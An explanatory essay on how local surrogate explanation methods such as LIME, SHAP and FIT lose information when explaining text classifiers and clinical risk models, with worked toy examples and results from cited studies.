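# Information loss in simplified local explanations of text and clinical prediction models

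## What a local explanation keeps and what it leaves out

A local explanation is a simplified account of one prediction from a machine-learning model. It is usually a short list of words or measurements with a weight beside each, or a single if-then rule, while the calculation it summarizes can involve millions of numbers. Researchers build such explanations for models that sort text and models that estimate a patient's risk, because nobody can follow the original calculation by reading it. The explanation is readable only because it leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an interpretation is an approximation, so it "by definition loses information". Methods differ in which information they lose and in whether a reader can notice the loss.

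### What the models do, and why people ask about one prediction

A text classifier takes a piece of writing and outputs a score, usually a probability, for each category. Software turns the words into numbers, a neural network (a long chain of multiplications and simple non-linear steps, with weights set during training) turns those numbers into scores, and a threshold turns each score into a yes or a no. One application is medical coding, because most US healthcare payers require hospitals to attach diagnosis and procedure codes to each patient's record. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) studies a classifier that takes a discharge summary, the document describing a patient's stay, and outputs a probability for each of 8,922 codes. The classifier has over six million learned parameters, none of which is meaningful to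 a reader on its own.

A clinical risk model similarly takes measurements such as age, heart rate and white-cell count and outputs one probability, for instance the probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In both cases, "original model" means the trained model whose prediction needs explaining.

A doctor who sees only a predicted probability can't check the reasons behind it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a hypothetical model that predicts flu. An explanation shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it, and she can compare that with what she knows about flu and the patient. High accuracy doesn't make this check unnecessary. The same paper describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy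 on posts held back from training. The explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class.

People also want explanations for different reasons. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, give the example of a refused loan. The customer wants to know how they differ from similar customers who got a loan, while a regulator looks for signs of discrimination in the same model. An explanation may therefore leave out information that one of them doesn't need but the other does.

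### The general procedure

Poyiadzi and colleagues reduce the common procedure to two steps, building a set of inputs and fitting a simple model to it. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of one widely used method and its many variants, count four. For tracking losses it helps to count five. The analyst

1. splits the input into units, the words, phrases, medical concepts or measurements that the explanation can mention;
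2. generates a neighbourhood, a set of altered versions of the input;
3. runs the original model on each version and records the output;
4. fits a simple form to those outputs, either a weighted list (as LIME and SHAP do) or a rule (as Anchors does);
5. shortens the result for display.

The simple form from step 4 is a local surrogate: a model fitted to imitate the original one around a single input.

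To illustrate the first three steps, suppose a model flags sepsis only if a note contains "infection" and does not contain "no". A clinician writes "no infection". Each of the note's two units can be kept or removed, which gives four versions.

| Version of the note | "no" | "infection" | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no infection | present | present | 0 |
| infection | absent | present | 1 |
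| no | present | absent | 0 |
| (empty) | absent | absent | 0 |

Deleting "no" changes the output from 0 to 1 if the note contains "infection" and changes nothing otherwise. The two words interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Adding "infection" to an empty note raises the output by 1, and adding "no" to an empty note raises it by 0. These effects sum to 1, but the model returns 0 when the note contains both words.

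The whole neighbourhood in this example fits in a table. A text with 35 distinct words has about 34 billion versions, so methods used in practice take a sample of them. For text, LIME samples 5,000 versions by default.

### Where information drops out

Using single words as units discards their order. "No fever, infection confirmed" and "fever confirmed, no infection" contain the same four words, so a record of which words are present is identical for both. The toy model can't distinguish them either, but a neural classifier may well do so. Repetition is also lost. When LIME deletes a word, it deletes every copy (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*), so in a note reading "no fever, no infection" it never removes one "no" without the other. Binning loses similar detail in measurements. The version of LIME that Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed in *Explaining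 the Explainer* sorts each measurement into one of four bins by default, and its surrogate receives only whether an altered value falls in the patient's own bin. Two potassium readings in the same bin count as identical, however different the risk. No later step can repair a poor choice of units. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image patches can explain this model, because the tone isn't specific to any patch.

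The generated neighbourhood includes inputs that nobody would write. LIME picks the number of words to delete uniformly at random, so a text with 35 distinct words loses 18 of them on average. We may learn little about the original model's behaviour on real notes from its output on the remaining fragments, and Wood-Doughty and colleagues give this as a reason for avoiding invented inputs altogether. Even the toy table has this problem, since half of its rows are an empty note and a note reading "no".

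The choice of neighbourhood also determines what the explanation describes. Poyiadzi and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP with their basic settings on the same prediction, and the two gave conflicting explanations. This one randomly picked case shows that two methods with the same stated aim can extract different information from one model, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Querying the model records only its outputs, not how it computed them from the inputs.

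Fitting a linear surrogate loses interactions and curvature. A weighted list gives each unit one number, so it cannot express a condition such as "only if the other word is absent". Mardaoui and Garreau describe a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives all three words clearly positive weights and the remaining words weights near zero. They reasonably count this as a success, since those are the three words the model uses, but a reader of the list would not learn that "about" does nothing on its own. Similarly, if risk stays flat across the normal range of a blood test and then climbs steeply, a straight line fitted across both stretches will be too steep for the first and too shallow for the second. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful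 linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing the user that estimate.

Finally, LIME limits the number of words it displays, and an example in Mardaoui and Garreau's paper shows six. Twenty hidden words with weights of 0.02 each would together outweigh one visible word at 0.3. For the toy model, a one-word display would have to drop either "no" or "infection", and neither word alone conveys the rule. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a starker example from image recognition, where the heat map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the one explaining why it might show a transverse flute. The maps show which part of the image mattered but not what the network did with it.

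### Local and dataset-wide surrogates

A dataset-wide surrogate is a simple model or rule set fitted to the original model's predictions over a whole dataset, rather than over an invented neighbourhood around one case. It is then used to explain individual cases. Wood-Doughty and colleagues built one for the medical coding classifier by training linear models on the words of real discharge summaries to reproduce the classifier's probabilities.

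A surrogate for all patients is harder to fit, because one simple model may not be flexible enough to cover them all. A local surrogate has less to cover, but its result holds only near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features important across the whole dataset may not matter for a given case, and vice versa. Before using a surrogate to explain a high-stakes prediction, Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking whether it agrees with the original model on that prediction. This check is easy and worth doing, but it is unclear how much agreement proves.

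### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the original model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity on the generated neighbourhood, while Wood-Doughty and colleagues measure it on real notes held back from training, so figures from the two settings can't be compared.

Fidelity also depends on which outputs the analyst compares. At a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.92 from the original model and 0.55 from the surrogate lead to the same decision, even though the scores are far apart. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 are nearly equal but lead to different decisions. Score fidelity and decision fidelity are therefore separate quantities. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) reports score fidelity for a neural network that marks student writing.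 Its surrogates reproduced between 81% and 95% of the variation in the network's scores, so the paper treats its explanations as describing only that portion.

Rudin takes a stricter view, arguing that if a surrogate agrees with the original model only 90% of the time, a reader who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. The case-by-case check partly answers this objection, because anyone who can run both models can see where their outputs differ. It doesn't answer her other objection, that a surrogate may match the original's outputs without reflecting how the original produced them.

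That objection concerns faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the original model used to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg separate the two with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance is evidence of faithfulness.

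*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined the reasons that clinical language models cite for their answers. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms had driven the answer, and the best category, anatomical findings, reached 31.8%. These reasons came from the models' own generated text rather than from surrogates, but a clinician reading either kind of explanation can be misled about what drove the answer. Conversely, Wood-Doughty and colleagues note that an accurate explanation made up of enormous vectors of numbers would be faithful but useless.

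Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to measure, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail an all-or-nothing standard somewhere, and call instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness, perhaps for particular tasks or regions of input.

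### How a surrogate can match every output for different reasons

A surrogate can make the same predictions as the original model without using the same reasoning, as the toy model shows, so high fidelity does not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using fidelity to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This assumption holds in only one direction, because the same calculation gives the same outputs. A surrogate that disagrees with the original model is therefore not reproducing its calculation.

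A routine that returns 1 only when the entire note is the single word "infection" matches all four rows of the table, so its fidelity on that neighbourhood is perfect, but it does not check for the word "no". On the note "wound infection", the toy model returns 1 and the routine returns 0. No amount of sampling from this neighbourhood would reveal the difference, because deleting words from "no infection" can never produce "wound infection".

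Real data can also hide the difference between a surrogate and the original model when the units are correlated. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS doesn't use it. She says only that this is possible; outsiders can't check because COMPAS is secret. In hospital notes, a surrogate might give weight to "antibiotics" when the original model uses "infection", and the outputs would hardly differ as long as the two words kept occurring together.

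Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness, which is another name for fidelity, means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires their intermediate steps to match. A weighted list of words has no intermediate steps, so it can't have explanatory faithfulness, however high its fidelity.

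Examining the original model's internal activity may not show which algorithm it uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an experiment on a very small network trained to return 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms against the network's internal activity and found perfect implementations of both. For methods that use only inputs and outputs, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a problem it calls underspecification, in which several distinct explanations account for the same observations equally well. It proposes restricting which explanations are admissible, for example by requiring the smallest one that fits. This leaves fewer candidates, but the smallest explanation may not describe how the original model works.

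## Choosing the units: words, phrases, medical concepts or measurements

Before fitting the surrogate, the explainer converts the input into a record of its units, usually a row of ones and zeros marking which units are present. The surrogate sees only this record, so it gives the same score to any two notes with the same record. If the original model scores two such notes 0.9 and 0.3, the surrogate's score will be off by at least 0.3 for at least one of them. A larger sample or a more flexible surrogate would not remove this limit.

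Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that the choice of units also determines which question the explanation answers. They complain that developers mostly adopt default units without examining them. The defaults are to split text at spaces and to divide numeric ranges into bins that hold equal shares of the data.

### Units for text

Using single words as units loses their order, because LIME's record of a text has only one entry for each distinct word, as *bLIMEy* (2019) describes. The original model can still respond to word order, because the software stores the order separately and uses it to rebuild each text for scoring, as *LIMEtree* (2020) explains.

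When an explanation uses distinct words as its units, all occurrences of a word share one weight. "Stroke" gets the same weight under family history as under diagnosis. "Pain" gets one weight for both "severe flank pain" and "no chest pain", although the first reports a symptom and the second rules one out. In "denies chest pain, dyspnoea and fever", the word "denies" negates three symptoms, and its single weight doesn't show which of them mattered.

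Splitting a phrase also distorts the weights. Suppose a model returns 1 if a note contains all three words of "chronic kidney disease" and 0 otherwise. If we delete each word with probability one half and fit a linear surrogate by least squares, each word gets a weight of 0.25 and the intercept is −0.25. The surrogate therefore gives the intact note 0.5, while the model gives it 1. A reader who sees "disease" with a weight of 0.25 may conclude that any disease raises the score. Treating the phrase as one unit gives it a weight of 1 and a perfect fit. But a model that depended only on "kidney" would produce the same result, so the reader can't tell which words in the phrase affect the score.

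Sokol and Flach suggest adding n-grams, which are runs of adjacent words, to recover some of the word order. Skipgrams, which the rule-learning method UNRAVEL uses to build its rules, allow gaps between the words, so "no … infection" covers both "no infection" and "no sign of infection". But the same skipgram also matches "no fever, wound infection", where the patient does have an infection. Allowing gaps of up to three words also raises the number of word pairs in a 1,000-word note from 999 to nearly 4,000.

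Using whole sentences as units keeps phrases and most negations intact, but "no fever, but creatinine rose to 3.1" then gets a single weight, which could come from either half. Deleting sentences can still break the links between them. For example, removing the second sentence from "CT showed a renal mass. It proved to be a cyst" leaves a mass with no mention that it was a cyst. Large units also provide few distinct samples for fitting a surrogate. A four-sentence note has only 16 versions, because each sentence is either kept or deleted. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) make the same point about dropping words from very short texts in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*.

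Medical concepts group different wordings of the same idea. A dictionary or a trained recogniser maps "chronic kidney disease", "CKD" and "chronic renal failure" to one unit, as BioCIE does when it learns rules from clinical text. Clinicians probably want this grouping, but developers may not, because it hides cases where the model reacts to "CKD" and ignores the spelled-out term. The recogniser's mistakes also affect the explanation. A term it misses can never appear, and if it ignores negation, "no evidence of CKD" counts as CKD.

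### Long notes

Neural text classifiers accept a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and software usually cuts off the rest. Words beyond the cut can't affect the prediction, but they can affect the explanation. If the explainer deletes words from the full note before it is truncated, each deletion before the cut moves later text into the classifier's input. The weight of the deleted word then partly reflects the text that replaced it. Truncating the note first and explaining only the part that remains avoids this.

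In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) instead shortened notes to keywords. The notes were 467 discharge summaries of kidney-stone patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and often exceeded 6,000 tokens. A classifier, ModernBERT, predicted whether each patient stayed in hospital longer than the median.

Miok and colleagues extracted keywords with RaKUn, an algorithm that links each word of a note to the next and merges words with similar spelling. It ranks words by how often they lie on the shortest path between two other words, then joins neighbouring high-ranking words into phrases. They kept at most 512 phrases per note and passed them to the classifier as one string. The ranking does not depend on which words the classifier uses, so a decisive word that occurs only once could be dropped. The minimum token length of three characters would exclude "no". Merging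 similar spellings repairs typing errors, but it could also combine "dysphagia" (trouble swallowing) with "dysphasia" (trouble with language). Miok and colleagues concede that keywords may omit subtle context.

The classifier nevertheless did better on keywords than on raw text at every input length. With 512 tokens, its F1 score, which balances missed long stays against false alarms, was 0.767 for keywords and 0.665 for raw text. Miok and colleagues attribute this to the removal of redundant text. Another possible reason is that the keywords came from the whole note, while the raw-text version used at most 1,024 tokens of it. The assessment and plan tend to come last in these notes, so cutting off the end removes them.

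The researchers restricted LIME to a focus set for each note, made up of its keyphrases and the clinical entities identified by a recogniser called Med7. This focused variant deletes only words in that set. To compare it with ordinary LIME, they removed the highest-weighted words step by step and tracked the predicted probability of a long stay. A smaller area under the resulting curve means that the probability fell faster. Across 20 correctly classified long stays, the area was 0.668 for focused LIME and 0.742 for ordinary LIME.

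It is hard to judge how much this difference matters, because the paper gives no spread across the 20 notes and doesn't make clear which of its trained classifiers the curves describe. If the two curves came from different classifiers, the gap might have little to do with LIME. Three medical specialists also gave keyword-guided explanations a higher average rating, 3.15 against 2.58 out of 5, but they were rating reasoning that a language model had written, so their ratings are not evidence about LIME's word lists.

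Whether an explanation of a shortened note also explains the prediction on the full note depends on what the original model read. If the classifier reads the full note and LIME deletes only words in the focus set, the explanation applies to the full-note prediction. But it covers only what the focus words contribute, because the rest of the note stays constant and its effect becomes part of the surrogate's intercept.

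When a classifier reads only keywords, the word weights explain its prediction correctly, but they can't reveal that extraction dropped a "no", so the extraction step needs to be checked separately. The worst case is when an analyst makes predictions with a classifier that reads the full note, then feeds it only keywords to get a tidier explanation. If the classifier scores the full note 0.9 and the keywords 0.6, the explanation is for the 0.6, which nobody acted on. Even if the scores are equal, they could depend on different words.

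### Laboratory values and vital signs

Binning can hide differences between bins as well as within them. LIME records only whether a value falls in the patient's own bin, so for a patient with normal potassium, dangerously low and dangerously high values are recorded the same way. Sokol and Flach show that the weights of a least-squares surrogate then depend on how many samples fall in each bin. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.7 for low potassium, 0.1 for normal and 0.7 for high, and the patient's potassium is low. If the samples outside the patient's bin split evenly between normal and high, their average risk is 0.4, and low potassium gets a weight of 0.3. If nine in ten of them are normal, the average is 0.16 and the weight is 0.54, even though the patient and the model haven't changed. Sokol and Flach recommend placing the bin boundaries where the original model's predictions change,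 which a decision tree can do automatically.

Missing values cause a less visible problem. Software often fills a gap with the median of the other patients' values, a step called imputation. An explanation listing "HbA1c 5.8%, lowers risk" looks the same whether a laboratory measured HbA1c, a long-term marker of blood sugar, or the software filled it in. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, merged clinical records with a telephone survey that had collected no blood tests, so medians replaced the missing HbA1c and glucose values in 71.7% of the training records. They report that this lowered the SHAP values of both tests, even though doctors use them to diagnose diabetes.

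Imputation also seems to have lowered accuracy. The merged model reached an AUC of 0.848, meaning it ranked a random diabetic person above a random non-diabetic one 84.8% of the time. A model trained only on records with real measurements reached 0.978. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the whole gap to imputation, which is probably too strong, since the two figures describe different groups of people. Their result is still a good reason to show "measured or not" as a separate unit. The absence of a test can be informative, and *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) bases its predictor on that premise.

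Explanation methods divide credit differently among correlated measurements, which share information. In the diabetes study, high blood pressure ranked first by SHAP but twelfth by permutation importance, which shuffles one measurement across patients and records the loss of accuracy. According to the study, the model could recover much of the shuffled information from related measurements. One remedy is to score such measurements as a group. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) does this for intensive-care patients, for instance by combining heart rate with systolic and diastolic pressure. Removing a group lowered the model's AUC by only 0.004 to 0.011, and the largest group's figure had a spread of 0.015, so the experiment gives little evidence of which groups matter. A group score also can't show whether heart rate and blood pressure moved together or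 apart, a distinction Tonekaboni and colleagues consider clinically important.

### Measurements over time

A single weight for "heart rate" doesn't show when heart rate mattered. *Before the Clinic* (2025) gives the example of a coma score that declines for six hours before a high-risk prediction, a pattern that the latest value alone would not show.

Preprocessing removes some of the timing information before the original model runs. Tonekaboni and colleagues averaged measurements within each hour, so systolic pressures of 120 and 60 would become 90. They filled in missing vital signs with means and carried old laboratory results forward. An explanation might then attribute a lactate value from hour 22 to hour 30.

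Their method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), was an early attempt to score each measurement at each hour. It compares three predictions:

- *previous*, from the data up to the hour before;
- *full*, with all of the new hour's measurements added;
- *partial*, with only the measurement in question added.

For the partial prediction, a second neural network generates plausible values for the other measurements, and FIT averages the original model's outputs over them. The score is

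KL(full ‖ previous) − KL(full ‖ partial),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term is how much the prediction moved in that hour, and the second is how much of the move the measurement leaves unexplained. Suppose the predicted risk of death rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If lactate alone would have raised it to 0.5, lactate scores 0.38 − 0.02 = 0.36. If heart rate alone would have raised it to 0.25, heart rate scores 0.38 − 0.27 = 0.11.

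No measurement can score higher than the first term. In a slow decline, the prediction changes only a little each hour, so every score stays low, and the falling coma score could go almost unnoticed. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that capturing gradual trends would require a generator covering several time steps.

FIT was tested on MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the hospital database, by replacing each patient's 50 highest-scoring observations with earlier values. This lowered the AUC for mortality prediction by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for the next best method. For predicting ventilation and drug treatment, the drop was 0.050, and five other methods produced larger drops. The mortality test also included only patients whose predicted risk had changed sharply, which suits FIT because its scores are based on such changes.

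Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, got a very different ranking for mortality prediction on the same database. They removed the 50 most important points one at a time and added up the changes in the model's output. FIT scored 0.015, the second-lowest of 14 methods. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each value as the input moves from all zeros to its real values, scored 0.342, and their own method, TIMING, scored 0.366. Jang and colleagues designed both the measure and the top-scoring method, so independent confirmation would help. The two tests also differ in that the 2020 test measured lost accuracy, whereas this one counts any change in the output, in either direction.

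TIMING masks stretches of consecutive time steps during its calculation. Masking random single points instead gave 0.354, with standard errors of about 0.02, so masking longer stretches has little measurable benefit here.

Frequent predictions also produce a large volume of explanations. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 interpretability methods to a model that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes from 231 measurements. One week contains 465,696 values, and nine of the methods return a separate map of these values for each prediction. There is no agreed way to combine the maps. Maps only five minutes apart differed markedly, even though the patient was already in circulatory failure at both times. FIT's scores also jumped from one step to the next.

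Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn a mask over the chart, because these methods' scores changed smoothly and rose before the event. They judged this by eye on two patients. One of the two mask methods, DynaMask, also optimises for smoothness, so the smoothness of its maps is weak evidence about the original model. If that model relies on different measurements from one moment to the next, a smooth map is less faithful to it, even though the map looks more plausible.

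*GARLIC* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a patient who did not develop sepsis. Its model highlights stable vital signs around hour 21. The paper considers this clinically reasonable but concedes that it is unclear why similar stable points get less weight. Ordinary hospital charts also have gaps. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) says that three established explainers, TimeX, TimeX++ and ExtremalMask, were designed for dense, regularly sampled data.

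### Choosing a unit and testing it

The best unit depends on the original model. If the model ignores word order, using single words as units loses no order information that the model could have used. For any other model, the most direct test is to change the input in a way that the units don't capture and check whether the model's score changes. A surrogate built on those units must give both inputs the same score, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the difference between the model's two scores. Sentences and filled-in values need slightly different tests.

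| Unit | What speaks for it | Test that exposes a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | Fine detail, no medical software needed | Move "no" from one finding to another |
| Skipgrams | Capture phrases and short negations | Compare texts that share the skipgram but differ in meaning |
| Sentences | Keep wording and most negations intact | Delete single words inside the top-ranked sentence |
| Medical concepts | Pool synonyms, match clinical vocabulary | Swap a term for its synonym, or negate it |
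| Binned measurements | Give readable ranges | Move the value within its bin, or from one outside bin to another |
| Filled-in measurements | Allow a prediction despite gaps | Replace the inserted value with other plausible ones |
| One weight per measurement over time | Short enough to read quickly | Reverse the order of the readings |

Finer units aren't automatically better, and units can pass the test without being useful. Treating the whole note as one unit passes, because no two different notes share a record, but the explanation then contains nothing beyond the prediction itself. Using several levels of units could be a compromise. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) first shows whether vital signs or notes dominated a prediction, then which time points, variables or phrases dominated within that source. Each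 level still needs its own test, because the phrase weights can be wrong even when the split between notes and vital signs is correct.

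## Generating the altered inputs, and why the result can change between runs

The choice of units determines which changes an explanation can describe, but the analyst still has to decide how to make them. Deleting "infection" from a note and replacing it with "fracture" both test the same unit, but the original model may respond very differently to each. Most methods also pick the altered versions at random, so two runs on the same note can give different explanations.

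### Deleting and replacing words

LIME alters a text by deleting words, which requires no other data and never adds a word. However, deletion can create a statement that the original text didn't make. For example, deleting "fever" and "but" from "no fever but infection confirmed" leaves "no infection confirmed". If the model being explained takes word order into account, its score will probably fall. The surrogate will then show "fever" and "but" as raising the score, although the score fell because the deletion negated "infection confirmed".

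Replacing each removed word with a placeholder keeps the other words in position, so "no" doesn't end up directly in front of "infection". Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) call this input occlusion in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, and group it with deletion because both methods ignore how the words of a text depend on each other and can produce texts unlike any real one. The placeholder is also part of the input, and a classifier trained on ordinary notes won't necessarily treat it as neutral.

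A language model can fill the gap with a plausible word instead. In "no infection", for instance, it might replace "no" with "wound". The weight of "no" then depends on which alternatives the language model rates as likely. The language model can also put the original word back. In "denies chest …", the most likely word is "pain", so if "pain" was the original word, the text often stays the same but the word is still recorded as replaced. This pulls the weight of "pain" towards zero, however much the model being explained relies on it.

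The analyst can avoid invented text by fitting the surrogate to real inputs that resemble the one being explained. Doctor XAI, a method for patients' diagnosis histories, uses a medical ontology to judge resemblance. Correlated words such as "infection" and "antibiotics" stay together in real notes, whereas deletion can separate them. However, few real notes will be close to any given note.

### LIME on hospital discharge summaries

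Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tested LIME on clinical text in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*. They used the same 467 kidney-stone summaries and length-of-stay task as the keyword study, with a ModernBERT classifier that read at most 1,024 tokens of each summary.

In each of 20 test summaries, LIME's ten highest-ranked tokens were deleted one at a time, in order of rank. Removing the first one or two typically caused a sharp drop in the probability of the predicted class, but after the third or fourth, further deletions changed little. Deleting random tokens produced a more gradual decline. LIME therefore found tokens that mattered to this classifier, but a reader who studies all ten may be reading too much into the last six. However, the last six might have mattered in the intact note and had little effect here because the strongest evidence was already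 gone and the probability had already dropped.

They also pooled the top ten tokens from each of 20 summaries, 200 in all, and looked at which recurred. The most frequent included underscores, numbers, and function words such as "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered these out, the most frequent terms included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral". They don't report how many of the 200 were stopwords (very common words that text software often discards).

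Miok and colleagues treat such tokens as a weakness of LIME, but the classifier may be using them. "No" carries a lot of information in a clinical note, and the underscores in MIMIC notes mark removed names and dates. A long stay may well generate more names and dates, so a classifier could use the underscores, and listing them would then be correct. In that case, filtering the list would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful. Deleting only the underscores from a set of summaries and checking whether the predictions change would help show whether the classifier uses them.

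The third demonstration used an invented note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, hypertension and kidney disease who arrives with chest pain and raised cardiac markers. LIME's random masking produced 500 altered versions. For 86 of them (17.2%), including some with only ten tokens, the classifier gave a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One version, which scored 0.778, ended "presented with pain. Vitals. Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin."

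The 17.2% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the classifier's score for the intact note. A score of 0.778 would be a substantial fall from 0.95 but a rise from 0.5. The intact note was also unusual for this classifier, which was trained only on kidney-stone patients, while the invented woman seems to be having a heart attack. A high score on a fragment isn't necessarily a fault. A model that added up evidence from single words would score fragments confidently, and LIME would describe that model well. Fragments become a problem when the model processes them differently from real notes, and a count of high scores can't show whether it does.

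All of this comes from one classifier of unstated accuracy, two samples of 20 summaries and one invented note. Miok and colleagues also list instability among LIME's failings and say that the third demonstration shows it indirectly. They didn't run LIME twice on the same note to compare the results, so they assert the instability without measuring it, though other groups have measured it.

### How much distant versions count

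Surrogate methods usually try to limit the influence of badly mangled texts by giving them less weight in the fit. A common choice is

weight = exp(−d² / σ²),

where *d* is the distance between the altered text and the original, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls off. For text, *d* is often the cosine distance, which comes to 1 − √(share of distinct words kept) when the only change is deletion.

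With a width of σ = 0.25, a note that has lost half its words gets a weight of 0.25 and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.0006, so the first counts about 450 times as much as the second. With σ = 0.75, the weights are 0.86 and 0.44, and the first counts only about twice as much. But a narrow width leaves fewer samples with any real influence, which makes the result noisier. The distance also doesn't reflect meaning. Deleting "no" from a 400-word note barely increases the distance, though it may reverse the diagnosis.

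### When the neighbourhood misses the decision boundary

A neighbourhood can also miss the values at which the model's decision changes. Suppose a model flags patients whose creatinine exceeds 2.0, and the patient's value is 0.9. If all the altered values lie between 0.7 and 1.1, the model flags none of them, and a surrogate fitted to its decisions shows creatinine having no effect. A much wider neighbourhood would include flagged patients, but also distant regions where the prediction depends on other measurements.

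Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) studied this problem on tabular data in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. For tables, LIME draws its samples from a distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, wherever the case to be explained lies, and relies on the distance weights to make the fit local. They tested this on "half-moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The boundary between the classes curves, so its slope varies. Yet the straight boundaries LIME fitted for three widely separated points had similar slopes, close to the overall trend, because features that matter across the whole dataset had obscured those that matter locally.

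Their alternative, LocalSurrogate, first looks for the boundary by generating points in a growing sphere around the case until the original model assigns one of them to the other class. It then samples evenly in a sphere around that point and fits a linear surrogate there.

Laugel and colleagues compared the methods by measuring how well each surrogate agreed with the original model close to each case, within 5% of the distance to the farthest point in the data. The scores are AUCs, so 1 means the surrogate ranks the two classes perfectly. The original model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

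| Dataset | LIME | LIME with a narrower kernel | LocalSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On half-moons, narrowing the kernel worked nearly as well as moving the centre. On the four real datasets, narrowing hardly helped, even though the researchers had tuned the width for each one. Sampling at the boundary raised the narrower version's score by 0.09 to 0.15 on those datasets. This is fairly good evidence that changing the kernel width alone can't fix the problem for tabular data.

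However, moving the centre to the boundary means the surrogate describes what would flip the decision. A doctor whose patient has a predicted risk of 0.95 may want to know what pushed it so high, and the measurements that matter there can differ from those that matter at 0.5. The nearest boundary also depends on how the software scales the measurements, because within a sphere one unit of scaled potassium counts as the same distance as one unit of scaled age. Laugel and colleagues also acknowledge that their evaluation misses cases where the sphere used for scoring is too small to contain any boundary.

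### Generating realistic text

Texts have no obvious equivalent of a growing sphere, because a sentence can't be shifted by a small numerical distance. Text generators such as autoencoders offer a way around this. An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a text into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into text. Changing the numbers slightly and decoding them produces a new text, ideally one that is fluent and similar to the original.

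XSPELLS, which Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri, in *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*, introduced for short texts, uses an autoencoder as follows. It

1. encodes the input;
2. picks random rows of numbers near it and decodes them into texts;
3. runs the original model on these texts;
4. fits a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests, to the rows of numbers and the model's labels;
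5. uses the tree to choose example texts with the same label as the input and others with a different label, and lists the commonest words in each group.

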